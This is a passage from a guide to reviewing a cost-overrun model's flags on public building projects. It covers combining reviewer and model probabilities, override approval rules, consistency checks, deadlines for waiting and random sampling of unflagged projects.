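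A reviewer who disagrees with the model should not automatically split the difference. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that the right way to combine two probabilities depends on where they came from. Suppose the reviewer puts the chance of an overrun at 30% and the model puts it at 80%:

- If only one of them is working from the right picture of the project, and either is equally likely to be, the answer is the average, 55%.
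- If both rely on the same evidence, averaging on the scale of log-odds gives 57%.
- If they use independent evidence, the answer can be much higher than either figure.

Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. For independent evidence, the rule is:

combined odds = reviewer's odds × model's odds ÷ base-rate odds

With a base rate of 10%, this gives odds of 0.43 × 4 ÷ 0.11, or about 15 to 1, which is a probability of 94%. The result is so high because both sources contain evidence of trouble, since even the reviewer's 30% is three times the base rate. Only this answer exceeds the 60% that would justify the new roof.

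The calculation assumes that both probabilities are accurate and that the evidence is independent. The evidence is unlikely to be independent if the reviewer and the model used the same cost report, so the reviewer should note any evidence the model did not have, such as a call to the roof maker.

Some organisations may want to require a supervisor's approval before anyone rejects a flag. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study of child-welfare hotline workers, who followed the algorithm less often when its displayed score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This suggests that people may still override wrong scores under an approval rule, but it does not show whether they would have done so more often without one.

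An organisation can also use records to check whether reviewers treat similar cases alike. The same paper describes a bail reform in Kentucky that used risk scores to set a recommended default. Judges overrode the default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. A council could compare how often its reviewers excuse flags on projects run by familiar contractors and on projects run by new ones.

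The deadline in step 7 also applies to waiting. Some project managers Kockum interviewed held off after a warning, hoping the problem would pass. That can be sensible, but the swimming pool's manager should write down what would end the wait, such as the roof maker missing its 4 May delivery date. Otherwise, the manager could keep postponing the decision until the standard roof was no longer an option.

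### Checks on projects without a flag

If people review only flagged projects, they cannot find the problems that the model misses. In the earlier example, 10 of the 415 unflagged projects (2.4%) overran. With the swimming pool's costs, even a perfect review saves money only when more than 2.5% of the projects reviewed would overrun, so fully reviewing every unflagged project would lose a little money.

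A random sample would be cheaper. If the organisation checked 40 of the 415 projects, it would have a 64% chance of including at least one of the ten missed overruns, and would include about one on average. Full reviews of the 40 would cost £200,000. Checking only their main documents, at £500 a project, would cost £20,000, and the organisation could reserve full reviews for projects with problems in those documents.

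The sample would also help the organisation estimate how many overruns the model misses, although one round of 40 projects is too small for a reliable figure. If reviewers found no problems in those 40, the real rate among unflagged projects could still be as high as about 7%. The organisation would need to repeat the sample, and to follow the projects to completion because a reviewer can miss the same problem as the model.

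The organisation could mix the sampled projects with the flagged ones, which would also make step 1 of the review possible.

Staff also need a way to request a review when the model has not raised a flag. For example, a site engineer who finds water in the excavation should not have to wait until the problem appears in the cost data.
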